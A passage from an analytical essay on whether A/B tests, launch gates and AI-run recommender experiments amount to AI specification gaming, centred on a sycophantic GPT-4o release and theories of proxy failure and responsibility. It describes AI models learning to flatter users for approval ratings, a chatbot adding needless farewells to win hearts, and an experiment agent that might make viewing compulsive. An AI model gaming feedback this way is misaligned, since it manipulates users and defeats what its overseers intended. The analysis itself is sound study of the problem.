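The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners from one copy of the environment to another, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier moves. This largely worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation. An ordinary A/B test, by contrast, keeps each user on the same version throughout, so a version that makes its users dependent is also credited with their later visits. Reassigning users every day would remove that advantage but also hide the slow harms that long tests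 are meant to catch.

### What would adapt

The word "games" suggests an agent, and a gate doesn't seem much like one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if that behaviour had different effects, whether or not the system has thoughts. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, since it would set them differently if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

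Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a machine learning policy that has finished training is generally not an agent by their definition, while the training process is. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

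To apply the test to a product loop, suppose that people's tastes changed and flattery began to drive them away.

A frozen model would keep flattering users even if fewer of them came back. HH's weights were fixed, and its conversations didn't include the proportion of users who returned the next day. A frozen chatbot can still adjust to what it reads during a chat, so it may stop complimenting a user who writes that he hates compliments, but that doesn't enable it to adapt to a fall in the return rate.

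An online learner would adapt. If Cursor's users began to dislike some habit of its coding model, their reactions would feed into the next update within hours. The system that adapts consists of the model and Cursor's updating process.

An A/B programme would adapt too, because plainer candidates would start to beat flattering ones in its tests. It could do this only if the engineers had built a plainer candidate, and it would respond more slowly than an online learner. But by this definition the programme is still an agent, while the individual version usually isn't.

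Kenton and colleagues also test what an agent values for its own sake by imagining a variable cut off from everything it leads to and asking whether the agent would still adapt to changes in it. Suppose return visits no longer brought in subscriptions or indicated that people found the product useful. A programme that mechanically ships the version with the highest return rate would keep selecting for return visits, so that is what it optimises, whatever the company says the programme is for. If managers would notice and switch to another metric, return visits are only a means, and the relevant agent is the company.

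This is the best argument for locating the gaming in the selection process, but it relies on a broad definition of an agent. The definition counts a thermostat and its designers together as an agent, so it would be surprising if it excluded an A/B programme. The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. It is accurate to model these as two agents or, in less detail, as one. Treating only the critic as an agent is a mistake, because the analysis then implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, when the two parts together clearly are.

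Training and the launch gate can go wrong in the same way. Examining only one of them can miss the problem, because the training signal may contain no push towards dependence and the gate may seem to be only a team choosing among the versions it was given. In April 2025 training produced a flattering version, and that version passed the launch gate. Had users disliked flattery, training and the gate together would have behaved differently.

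### Would all tested software count?

Almost every large website runs A/B tests. If a launch gate can game a specification, then every shopping site with a misleading button would seem to be a case of AI specification gaming, and the term would no longer be useful.

Part of this worry comes from confusing optimisation with gaming. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's property website that compared five new designs for a "find a home" box with the existing one. The deciding metric was average revenue per user, and the site earned most of its revenue by sending people to partner sites. The best design raised revenue by almost 10 per cent. Selecting among the six versions gave the people who ran the test what they wanted, so it wasn't gaming unless they also intended something that the new box made worse.

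The broad reading also requires the process to be optimising the behaviour of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a feed that learns what to recommend, rather than a box on a web page. This excludes most A/B-tested software. The drawback is that two companies could use the same release gate with the same foolish metric, one on a checkout page and the other on a chatbot, and only the chatbot company would have a case of AI specification gaming. The critic can fairly say that "AI" then describes only the product being tested and does not help explain what went wrong.

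The two cases differ, though, in what people can see. Anyone can look at six designs for a box and say how they differ, and a web designer who adds a misleading button at least knows that it is there. But a new version of a chatbot may respond differently in millions of conversations, in ways that nobody wrote down. OpenAI, for example, couldn't fully describe its August 2024 update to GPT-4o. In terms of the five-candidate calculation, retraining a model can produce a lot of variation in appeal that no one asked for or inspected.

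That suggests a narrower version of the broad reading, in which a product loop counts as AI specification gaming only when training or selection, rather than a person, found the exploit. The tutor's teasers would not count, because an employee told it to end every lesson with one and the A/B test only confirmed that the trick works. HH's flattery would count, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, because no evidence suggests that an engineer set out to make it flatter people. The distinction will sometimes be hard to make, since an engineer may half expect flattery when adding a reward for thumbs-up clicks.

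### When AI agents run the experiments

The objection assumes that people propose the changes and run the tests, which is no longer always true. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which agents built on Google's Gemini language models improve the video recommender. An offline agent runs every five minutes, proposes changes to the recommender's code and scores them on past data. An online agent runs once a day, ranks the candidates, chooses which go into live experiments and ends the experiments that look unpromising. Both use a shared journal of earlier experiments. The engineers report several successful launches on YouTube.

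The proposals can include changes to the reward. In one of its roles, the agent searches users' logs for patterns, such as people watching shared videos for longer, and rewrites the recommender's training reward to reflect them. So the system searches for new specifications as well as better ways to satisfy the old one.

Wang and colleagues set the problem out as two nested optimisations. If Φ stands for the recommender's design, including its reward, then training finds the weights θ*(Φ) that do best on the training objective. The outer process looks for the design

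Φ* = argmax M(θ*(Φ)),

where M stands for the online metrics, subject to limits on things like training cost. They add that human researchers have traditionally done the outer optimisation. Engineers who run one of the world's largest product loops thus describe it as an optimiser wrapped round another optimiser, in which people used to be a component.

They know that the inner objective is a proxy, and write that a model might improve on a poorly defined reward "to the detriment of user satisfaction". They are less careful about M, which they call a measure of long-term user satisfaction in some places and a set of business metrics in others. They also say that satisfaction can't be observed directly. If so, M is a proxy too, and the outer loop can exploit it just as training can exploit the reward. The online agent's instructions include guardrails, such as not letting a given metric rise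 by more than 1 per cent, but these cover only what someone thought to measure.

Outside YouTube, *AgentX* (2026) presents a system, already in production, whose agents propose, code and evaluate recommender experiments at a pace that its developers say no manual workflow could sustain. *EvoRec* (2026) lists "human-free operation" of the whole cycle among its goals. Both papers are developers' accounts of their own work, so they warrant some scepticism. *RecHarness* (2026), a paper on a rival design, argues that agents left to choose their own direction waste many costly and noisy trials on ideas that fail. But even an agent with a low success rate can produce many more candidates and run many more rounds than a human team, and in the calculation above, the number of rounds did the most damage.

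None of this work concerns chatbots, and none of these developers reports that an agent gamed its metrics. But the prompt for YouTube's online agent lists the metrics in order of importance and instructs the agent to find the configurations that maximise them. The agent comes much closer to the aim standard than HH did, because it has a representation of the score and instructions to raise it. If such an agent found a reward that raised the metrics by making viewing compulsive, an AI system would have exploited the specification even on the narrow reading, though not the AI system that viewers were using.

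## The organisation as the one that games

What would it mean for a company to game its own specification? OpenAI chose both the metrics that HH, the flattering April version, had to satisfy and the rule for releasing it, and could have changed either. It was in the position of a student who sets and marks his own exam and has no reason to cheat, because he can ask easier questions.

It makes sense to say that a company games a metric if the company isn't treated as a single person. Managers may set a target, and a team below them may hit it without doing what the managers wanted. Or the whole company may do well on a measure that outsiders chose, such as the user numbers investors watch. Or nobody may be gaming anything, because the staff have come to treat the metric as the goal.

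### Targets set by managers

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the trouble with targets in the title of his 1975 essay, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) cites the essay as a classic and retells another early case. Lincoln Electric paid its typists for each keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. The typists gamed a specification that the company had written, so neither gamed its own rule.

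The American bank Wells Fargo made a costlier mistake of the same kind, without any AI. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that the bank measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, and put employees under intense pressure to raise it. Employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent, a figure the paper takes from an article by Harris and Tayler. These accounts raised the cross-selling figure without improving customer relationships.

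Deliberate gaming is harder to establish in a product team than in a bank. A clerk who opens a secret account knows that the customer didn't ask for it, but an engineer who keeps a chatbot version because more people came back may not know why they did, and their visits are real. The clearest case so far is the invented tutoring company, where an employee told the tutor to end every lesson with a teaser. If the managers wanted learners to return because they took returning as a sign of learning, that employee gamed their target. Nobody has reported that anyone at OpenAI knowingly released a flattering model in April 2025 to meet a target.

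Economists study such cases as a relationship between a principal, who sets the reward, and an agent, who responds to it. John and colleagues report that economists' models repeatedly show that the principal should weaken the reward when the agent can distort the measure, and that this helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the tutoring company's product team has ten weeks to divide between improving lessons and writing teasers. A week on lessons raises next-day return by 0.2 percentage points and the learning gain by 0.5 points. A week on teasers raises return by 0.4 and lowers the learning gain by 0.3. The team cares about learning for its own sake, but a bonus makes each point of return worth b times as much to it as a point of learning. To the team, a week on lessons is then worth 0.2b + 0.5 and a week on teasers 0.4b −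 0.3, so teasers are the better choice once b exceeds 4. With a bonus of 3, the team spends all ten weeks on lessons, and return rises by 2 points and learning by 5. With a bonus of 6, it spends all ten on teasers, and return rises by 4 points while learning falls by 3. Managers who looked only at return would conclude that doubling the bonus had doubled the team's success.

### Measures that outsiders use

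An organisation can game a measure that somebody else set. In the 2000s the British government set targets for waiting times in England's emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on a case study by Bevan and Hood, report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, some kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time.

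Investors in a chatbot company also have to rely on measures such as the current number of users, because they can't observe whether people will still find the product valuable in ten years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, then $500 billion, and to raise billions more for staff, chips and data centres. They add that success partly meant continually increasing the number of people who use ChatGPT and pay for it. If flattery brings in users who will later leave or sue, investors who rely on the user count will expect more than they get.

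Here the company could game a specification it didn't write, but there is little evidence that OpenAI did. Nobody has accused it of anything like the hospitals' relabelling of stretchers, such as inventing users, and no employee has reported that it released HH to impress investors. The pressure explains why return rates mattered so much inside the company, but it doesn't show that anyone set out to mislead the people exerting it.

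### When the metric becomes the goal

Managers may also come to act as though a performance measure were the strategy it was meant to represent, when it is only an imperfect proxy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*.

The psychological explanation is that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead. For example, when asked how common an event is, they may judge by how easily they can think of instances. Similarly, people at a launch meeting may answer the question of whether users came back instead of the harder question of whether the new version helped them.

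Two experiments by Choi and colleagues supported their prediction that managers would be most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less prone when it depended on several. These experiments are better evidence that pay contributes to surrogation than a scandal like Wells Fargo's, in which many things go wrong at once. They did not study chatbots, but a product team whose bonus depends only on the return rate would be in the position in which the effect was strongest.

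Using several measures may not help much if they share a flaw. The tutor's release C, which raised return and lowered learning, might also have raised star ratings and minutes per lesson. OpenAI's tests compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and flattery could raise all three. A team in that position would mistake one reason to launch for three independent ones.

Surrogation and deliberate gaming can occur in the same company. Thomas and Uminsky present Wells Fargo as a case of letting metrics replace strategy, which describes managers who mistook the number of products per customer for the customer relationship. The clerks who opened the secret accounts were gaming the metric deliberately, since they knew those accounts did not reflect a real relationship.

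OpenAI has publicly defended its return rate by saying that people come back to a useful product, which still treats returning and usefulness as different things. But staff can make that distinction in public and ignore it in a meeting, and outsiders don't know what the people at the launch meeting had in mind.

If OpenAI's staff had confused return visits with the goal they were meant to measure, the staff weren't gaming anything, because people can't exploit a gap they don't see. The gap would still have existed, since OpenAI's founders and the writers of its rules intended something other than return visits. Training and selection could have exploited it with the staff's approval. This confusion, called surrogation, would then have done harm because the people most likely to intervene would have seen no reason to.

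### Regulator, agent, proxy and goal

John and colleagues try to cover all these cases, along with others from biology and neuroscience, in a single account of what they call proxy failure. In this account, a regulator pursues a goal, the state it wants to bring about, by rewarding or selecting agents. It judges the agents by a proxy, an output or property of theirs that approximates the goal.

Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials feared the plague and offered residents one cent for each rat's tail to reduce the number of rats. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had started breeding rats for the reward. The officials were the regulator, the residents were the agents and the tails were the proxy.

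An agent in this account doesn't have to be a person, or even active. John and colleagues give the example of a social media company that acts as regulator to the videos on its platform and selects them by clicks and time spent. They say pressure towards failure arises when the feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that bypass the goal. In the tutor's case, clear explanations raise both return and learning, teasers raise only return, and a hard practice test may raise only learning. A company that rewards return hopes for clear explanations, but it also encourages teasers and may drive out the practice test. John and colleagues concede that nobody has rigorously tested their idea that greater complexity makes failure more likely, and they stress that the pressure doesn't always lead to failure.

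A product loop can fill the four roles in at least two ways.

| | The model as agent | The product team as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The training process and the engineers who set its reward | The managers who set the team's KPI |
| Goal | Replies that help the user | A product that people find useful and pay for |
| Proxy | Scores from thumbs ratings | Next-day return |
| How the proxy rises | Training strengthens whatever scored well | The team looks for changes that raise the number |
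| What makes failure worse | More weight on the proxy, more training, more varied behaviour | Bigger bonuses, tighter deadlines, weaker oversight |

If the model is the agent gaming the metric, flattery should grow with the weight on the thumbs signal, whatever the company pays its staff. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, needless farewells increased with the weight on hearts, which fits this prediction. If the product team is the agent, the problem should grow with what the team stands to gain or lose. It should also continue if training is frozen, because a team that still has to get users to return will turn to reminders, notifications or a teaser in the system prompt. A company could test the two explanations by removing the thumbs signal in one product and the target for returning users in another, then checking where the flattery and these tactics persist. No company has published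 such a comparison.

HH fits both assignments, at different stages. Training apparently produced the flattery, as one would expect under the first assignment. Staff then released HH despite a warning, as one would expect of people whose work is judged by usage.

John and colleagues allow for this, since a regulator at one level of an organisation can be an agent at another. They imagine a firm that wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department adopts revenue as its own goal and judges its staff by the number of phone calls they make. The staff then keep their calls short to make more of them. In a chatbot company, managers who want paying customers might judge the product team by return visits, and the team might then train the model on thumbs ratings.

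Higher levels can also limit failures at lower levels. If short calls lose too many sales, the firm loses money, and its managers have a reason to step in before it goes bankrupt. OpenAI's withdrawal of HH within days looks like this kind of correction. But it works only for failures that hurt the company, so the market will not correct flattery if flattered users keep subscribing.

John and colleagues use the term "proxy appropriation" for cases in which one level of a system makes use of a failure at another. Their example is aspartame, a sweetener that binds to a taste receptor that evolved to detect sugar. People choose it because they want the sweetness without the calories. John and colleagues suggest that fast-food companies do something similar when they profit from how their products act on the eater's reward system.

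A chatbot company that kept flattery in its product because it knew flattery retained subscribers would fit this description. It would have exploited a proxy its users rely on, since they judge a conversation partly by how it makes them feel. It wouldn't have gamed its own metric, which would have measured just what it wanted. This is a plausible meaning of the charge that a company "games" engagement, and a much more serious accusation than carelessness with a launch metric. The evidence on HH doesn't support that accusation, because OpenAI withdrew that version.

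### Objections to the account

Several commentators disputed the account in replies published alongside it. In one, Jonathan Bartlett objects that John and colleagues treat natural selection and deliberate choice as the same kind of process. A person can choose something for a future benefit, while natural selection can favour only what already works.

This objection applies to the two ways of filling the roles in a product loop, since a product manager can foresee what a teaser will do and training can't. John and colleagues can answer that the proxy drifts from the goal either way, which is enough for their purposes. But it isn't enough for deciding who gamed a specification, because foresight is much of what separates a person who cheats from a process that arrives at an exploit by accident.

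Bruce Burns argues in another reply that proxies often fail because the regulator and the agent want different things. Rat tails might have worked well enough as a proxy in Hanoi if residents had wanted the rats gone as much as the officials did. He concludes that the remedy may be to align people's goals rather than find a better proxy. This remedy suits a product team, whose members may already care about learning, as in the bonus example, but it is less helpful for a model, which had no competing interest before training.

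Pernu (2024) makes a more radical criticism in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, arguing that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on an observer's wider view of the system. That is true of HH, which did well by one of OpenAI's standards and badly by another. But not every view is equally relevant to a charge of gaming, which depends on what the people who set the specification wanted.

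### Whether a company can be an agent

Calling the organisation the one that games means treating it as something that can act. Many people find this natural, since they say every day that a company wants, decides or regrets something. Others take such statements as shorthand for what particular people in the company did.

The shorthand can be hard to spell out. Suppose, for example, that three people are deciding on a release, and all agree that it should go ahead only if the test results are good and the testers' warning is minor.

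| | Are the results good? | Is the warning minor? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product manager | Yes | No | No |
| Safety lead | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote on each question separately and act on the results, the company launches, even though two of them think it shouldn't. The decision comes from the company's procedure and can't be found by counting how many members want to launch.

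The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss cases of this form in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that to keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes go against the majority of its members on a question, so its judgements may differ from theirs. In their view, a group organised to form such judgements and act on them is an agent in its own right. But the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez denies in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that an organisation acts intentionally over and above the people in it. A critic like him could say that in the launch vote, three people agreed on a procedure and followed it, which leaves nothing for a fourth agent to do.

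Much of the argument about product loops doesn't depend on settling this. A team that games its managers' target and a meeting that mistakes the return rate for usefulness are both made up of people. Even when a company misleads its investors, we can often name the executives who chose what to report. List and Pettit's view is most useful where nobody in particular wanted the result, as in the vote. An investigator there wouldn't find an individual who gamed the metric, and would learn more from examining how the meeting turned opinions into a decision.

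### Is an organisational failure something else?

A critic may accept all this and still conclude that product loops have nothing to do with AI specification gaming, because Wells Fargo had the same trouble without AI and so the fault lies in how companies use targets. Thomas and Uminsky give this distinction some support. They note that "reward hacking" typically refers to the algorithm's internal behaviour, whereas they are mainly interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behaviour.

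One way to test the critic's claim is to remove the AI from a case and see whether the failure remains. The Wells Fargo case involved no AI, and the tutoring company's teaser would remain because an employee could put the same line at the end of a printed lesson, so the critic is right about both. But HH's flattery came from training. If OpenAI had used fixed replies written by its staff, someone would have had to write the flattery on purpose.

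If a program had made the release decision by following the results of the tests on users, it would also have released HH, which had the best results. The failure therefore needed the AI system but didn't need any person to make a bad decision. OpenAI's staff did make one, so HH involved an organisational failure as well. The critic wrongly assumes that it must have been one or the other.

### A launch gate with and without a warning

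The same comparison shows where the two readings of specification gaming differ. Suppose two companies have identical candidate versions and test results. At one, a program releases whichever version has the highest return rate. At the other, people see the same ranking, hear from experienced testers that the top version seems off, and release it anyway. The same model reaches users in both cases.

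On the narrow reading, the answer is the same for both companies because they released the same model. If the model learned to flatter where flattery predicts approval, it had gamed the specification before either company's gate opened. If it flatters because an employee put an instruction in its system prompt, it did not game the specification, regardless of how either gate works. Defenders of this reading would describe releasing the model despite a warning as bad management rather than specification gaming.

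On the broad reading, the company with the automatic gate is a clear case of specification gaming. The company with the warning is harder to judge, and much depends on whether any warning could have stopped the release. If good numbers always led to a release there, the people at the meeting were part of the search, much as the program was. If a clearer warning would have stopped the release, they used their judgement and got it wrong.

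The evidence on HH is mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and OpenAI's later promise to let behavioural problems block a launch suggests that such concerns could not do so before. But OpenAI also called the release a wrong decision, which implies that the meeting could have decided against it.

Under the narrower version of the broad reading, the only test is whether training or selection, rather than a person, found the exploit. HH passes that test with or without the warning, because the flattery was in the model before the testers complained about it. The warning did change how much the company knew when it released the version.

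That knowledge matters more for GG, the March version that OpenAI restored in HH's place. If GG was sycophantic too, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, training may have produced its flattery in March without anyone noticing, but at the end of April people at OpenAI accepted it in exchange for GG's technical gains.

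## When several parts contributed: cause and responsibility

OpenAI's staff could have stopped HH at the launch meeting, but they wouldn't have needed to if training hadn't taught the model to flatter people. After a failure like this, the people who set the reward can blame the launch decision, while those at the meeting can blame the model. One way to check such claims is to replace one part of the loop, keep the rest, and see whether the failure persists.

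### Replacing one part at a time

The answer depends on what replaces the staff. A program that followed the test results would also have released HH, but people who let testers block a launch probably wouldn't have, so the staff could have done better. An investigator should usually compare each part with an alternative the company could reasonably have used at the time.

Removing one part and keeping the rest means that the other parts still work by the same rules, but their results can change. For example, without thumbs ratings in the reward, training would have produced a different model with different A/B results, and the testers might have had nothing to object to.

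| Part of the loop | Replacement | Would users still have got a version as flattering as HH? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another language model, trained and selected in the same way | Probably |
| Reward signal | The same rewards without thumbs ratings | Unclear |
| Metric at the gate | A score that falls when the model flatters | Probably not |
| Decision-makers | People who let testers block a launch | Probably not |

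Another language model would probably have learned to flatter too, since Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in two families of models that they trained on simulated users' ratings. The effect of the thumbs signal is harder to judge because OpenAI blames several changes together. The company could test this by retraining HH without the signal, much as Meta trained a version of its chatbot with no reward for hearts. Testing a different gate metric takes less work because a company can rescore its old candidates without retraining them, but nobody can rerun the launch meeting.

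### When both faults are needed and when either is enough

Replacing one part at a time can mislead. In a simplified case where a company releases a flattering model, there are two possible faults: the company trains the model on user ratings, and the people at the launch meeting ignore the testers' objection. If the ratings reward always produces flattery, the testers always notice it, and heeding them always stops the release, then the failure requires both faults.

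In a variant of the story, either fault alone is enough to cause the flattery. The system prompt contains a line telling the chatbot to be as encouraging as possible, and the testers object to it. If the people at the meeting ignore the objection, the line stays and makes any model flatter users. If they accept it, the company deletes the line, but a model trained on user ratings flatters users anyway.

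| Ratings reward | Testers' objection | Outcome if the failure needs both faults | Outcome if either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Ignored | Flattery | Flattery |
| Present | Heeded | No flattery | Flattery |
| Absent | Ignored | No flattery | Flattery |
| Absent | Heeded | No flattery | No flattery |

If both faults are present and the failure needs both, removing the reward or heeding the testers prevents it. But if either fault is enough, removing only the reward or deleting only the line in the prompt changes nothing, because the other still produces flattery. The engineers and the people at the meeting can then each say truthfully that the users would have been flattered anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that neither fault mattered.

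Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by allowing other changes first. Roughly, a part counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it once certain other things were different. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the part becomes decisive. A part that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each vote for him has degree 1.

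If the flattering release needs both faults, removing either one would prevent it, so k is 0 and each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either fault is enough to cause the release, one must be removed before the other becomes decisive, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

These numbers measure how critical each part was to the outcome. They aren't shares of blame, and in the first case they add up to 2. They can also fall without anyone behaving better. If the company added a third defect that could produce the flattery by itself, the degree of each would drop to 1/3, though nobody would think better of the company. In practice, a degree of 1/3 means the team could repair any two of the three defects and still ship a flattering chatbot.

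*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead compares the parts of a single case with one another. It builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Applied here, a fault's share is the chance that its repair is the one that stops the flattery when the faults are repaired in random order. With two faults, each gets a share of one half, whether the failure needed both or either one was enough. The shares are therefore the same for both versions of the release.

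Shapley values distinguish better than degrees of responsibility between faults in a mixed case. Suppose the encouraging prompt is enough to produce flattery, while the ratings reward produces it only in combination with a gate that favours approval. To stop the flattery, the company has to delete the encouraging line from the prompt and repair either the reward or the gate. All three faults have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although every fix requires changing the prompt. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the prompt and 1/6 each for the reward and the gate.

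Backups also make responsibility harder to measure. If an automatic gate releases a flattering version on Monday, and a meeting on Friday would have released it anyway, the gate alone caused the release. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock arrives. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the analyst may imagine that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that out as unrealistic. So even a number that looks exact depends partly on which alternatives the analyst considers realistic.

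People's everyday judgements also depend on what seems normal, as Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. That may be why some people who retell the GPT-4o case blame only the thumbs signal. According to OpenAI's fuller account, the signal was new, while the A/B test and the launch meeting were routine.

### From cause to blame

Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. By design, this measure excludes intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, and it assumes that all the relevant facts are known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame: the degree of responsibility a person should expect an action to have, given what they believe before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner,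 and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the release needs both faults, and the staff at the launch meeting hear only that the model feels slightly off. If they put the chance of serious flattery at 20 per cent, their degree of blame for going ahead is 0.2. If the testers tell them plainly that the model is sycophantic, and they put the chance at 90 per cent, their degree of blame is 0.9. The meeting's causal role is the same in both cases, so it matters for blame whether anyone named sycophancy to the people who decided. OpenAI and some of its employees seem to disagree about whether anyone did.

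Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have known than what they actually knew. A doctor who gives a patient a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know it was high. OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy but didn't include a test for it in its release decision, so a critic could reasonably use a higher figure than the staff had in mind.

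If the staff knew when they restored GG, the March version, that it flattered people, their degree of blame was higher than when they first released it. But the formula doesn't take into account that one alternative, leaving HH in place, would have been worse.

Philosophers usually require more than a causal contribution before they call somebody morally responsible. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) require three kinds of responsibility: role, causal and capacity. They follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain had the job of keeping the ship safe (role), his drinking helps to explain the wreck (causal), and he was presumably capable of staying sober (capacity). Capacity also includes having access to the relevant facts. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply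 contributes a little to the next model's flattery, but it isn't his job to oversee its training, and he can't see what his click will do. The person who approves the release does have that job, as well as access to the relevant facts.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone meets these conditions when a machine learns. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary idea that people must know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. His argument goes roughly as follows:

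1. It is just to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it follows while it is working, in response to surroundings its makers can't foresee.
3. So neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control everything it does.
4. So for some of its behaviour, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.
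5. Society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to find some way of dealing with this gap.

Matthias gives the example of a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it couldn't have predicted this particular wait.

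How well does the argument fit a product loop whose owner chose the metric, saw the results and could roll back?

The first premise is plausible, but people can be responsible for more than a machine's individual actions. Matthias himself allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Likewise, the owner of a product loop chooses a metric, approves a version and decides whether to leave it running. The owner can control these decisions without predicting every reply.

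The second premise fits Cursor's coding model better than GPT-4o. HH's weights stayed fixed while people used it, so OpenAI could test the exact version it was about to release. Cursor updates its model every few hours, so it has less time to check each version, but it chose that schedule and could slow it down.

The third premise is true of single replies, since no one at OpenAI could have predicted what HH would tell a particular user on a particular evening. But the complaint about HH concerns a tendency across millions of conversations, which a company can measure. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that this one won't fail. That is a fair reply to somebody asking about one missed meeting, but a poor one to somebody asking why a company released a chatbot that routinely flattered people when it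 could have counted how often that happened.

Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do or acts too fast for them. People can't supervise every conversation with a chatbot, but a release happens slowly enough for them to stop it, and OpenAI reversed the release of HH within days. Once the owner of a loop has seen what is wrong with a version and can undo it, there is no responsibility gap if they leave it in place.

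An owner that saw only a return rate, which doesn't reveal flattery, still decided what to measure. Rubel and colleagues hold that access to information includes what someone could reasonably have found out, so a company can't escape responsibility by declining to look.

The argument is strongest for harm that occurs before anyone could have detected it. Suppose a new version harms 2 per cent of its users in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. A rollback comes too late for the first of them, and blaming the staff might well be unjust, but the company could still owe those users an explanation. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that people may have to answer for a harm because of their position or their ability to explain it, even if they didn't directly cause it.

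### Where blame gets lost or misplaced

Even when somebody is responsible, it can be hard to say who. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, warned that computers were eroding accountability. One obstacle she described is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that it isn't obvious whom to blame when it causes harm. Cooper and colleagues have applied her warning to machine learning.

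The problem could easily have arisen when OpenAI combined separate changes into one version of GPT-4o. If only the combination made the model flattering, no team could have seen the flattery in its own results. Voting would spread the responsibility even more thinly. If seven people vote unanimously for a release and the majority decides, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/4. If 21 people do the same, it is 1/11.

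Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier", and they recommend checking each stage of development, not only the finished system. But checking each change might not have caught HH if its flattery appeared only after the changes were combined. A company that combines many people's work also has to make someone responsible for the result.

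Another of Nissenbaum's obstacles is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. As Cooper and colleagues report, she compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet does the damage but has no intent. In a product loop, this can happen when a company writes in its incident report only that the model learned to exploit user feedback, and leaves out the people who decided to train on that feedback. Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which developers excuse an error by saying that the system is performing as specified. For example, a chatbot that flatters users in 5 per cent of its replies may pass a company's test, but only because somebody chose to allow that much flattery.

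Users can become scapegoats too. Cooper and colleagues note that when people take part in building a system that later harms them, a company can shift the blame to them. Thumbs ratings make this easy, because the company can say that its users asked for flattery.

Rubel and colleagues describe a related wrong they call agency laundering. In their example, a university department head wants to abolish a field of study. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the field's angry supporters that the committee decided. By their definition, a person launders her agency when she is responsible for a matter, gives a process a part in deciding it, and presents that process as neutral or reliable. Doing this must also obscure her own part, so that she fails to account properly for what happened.

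An A/B test could serve as the committee. Suppose the managers of the invented tutoring company already know that ending lessons with a teaser will bring more learners back. They want the teasers but expect the company's teachers to complain. So they run a test, ship the version with the higher return rate and announce that learners have chosen it. The numbers are real, but the managers chose a measure they knew the teasers would win on, and their explanation to the teachers leaves this out.

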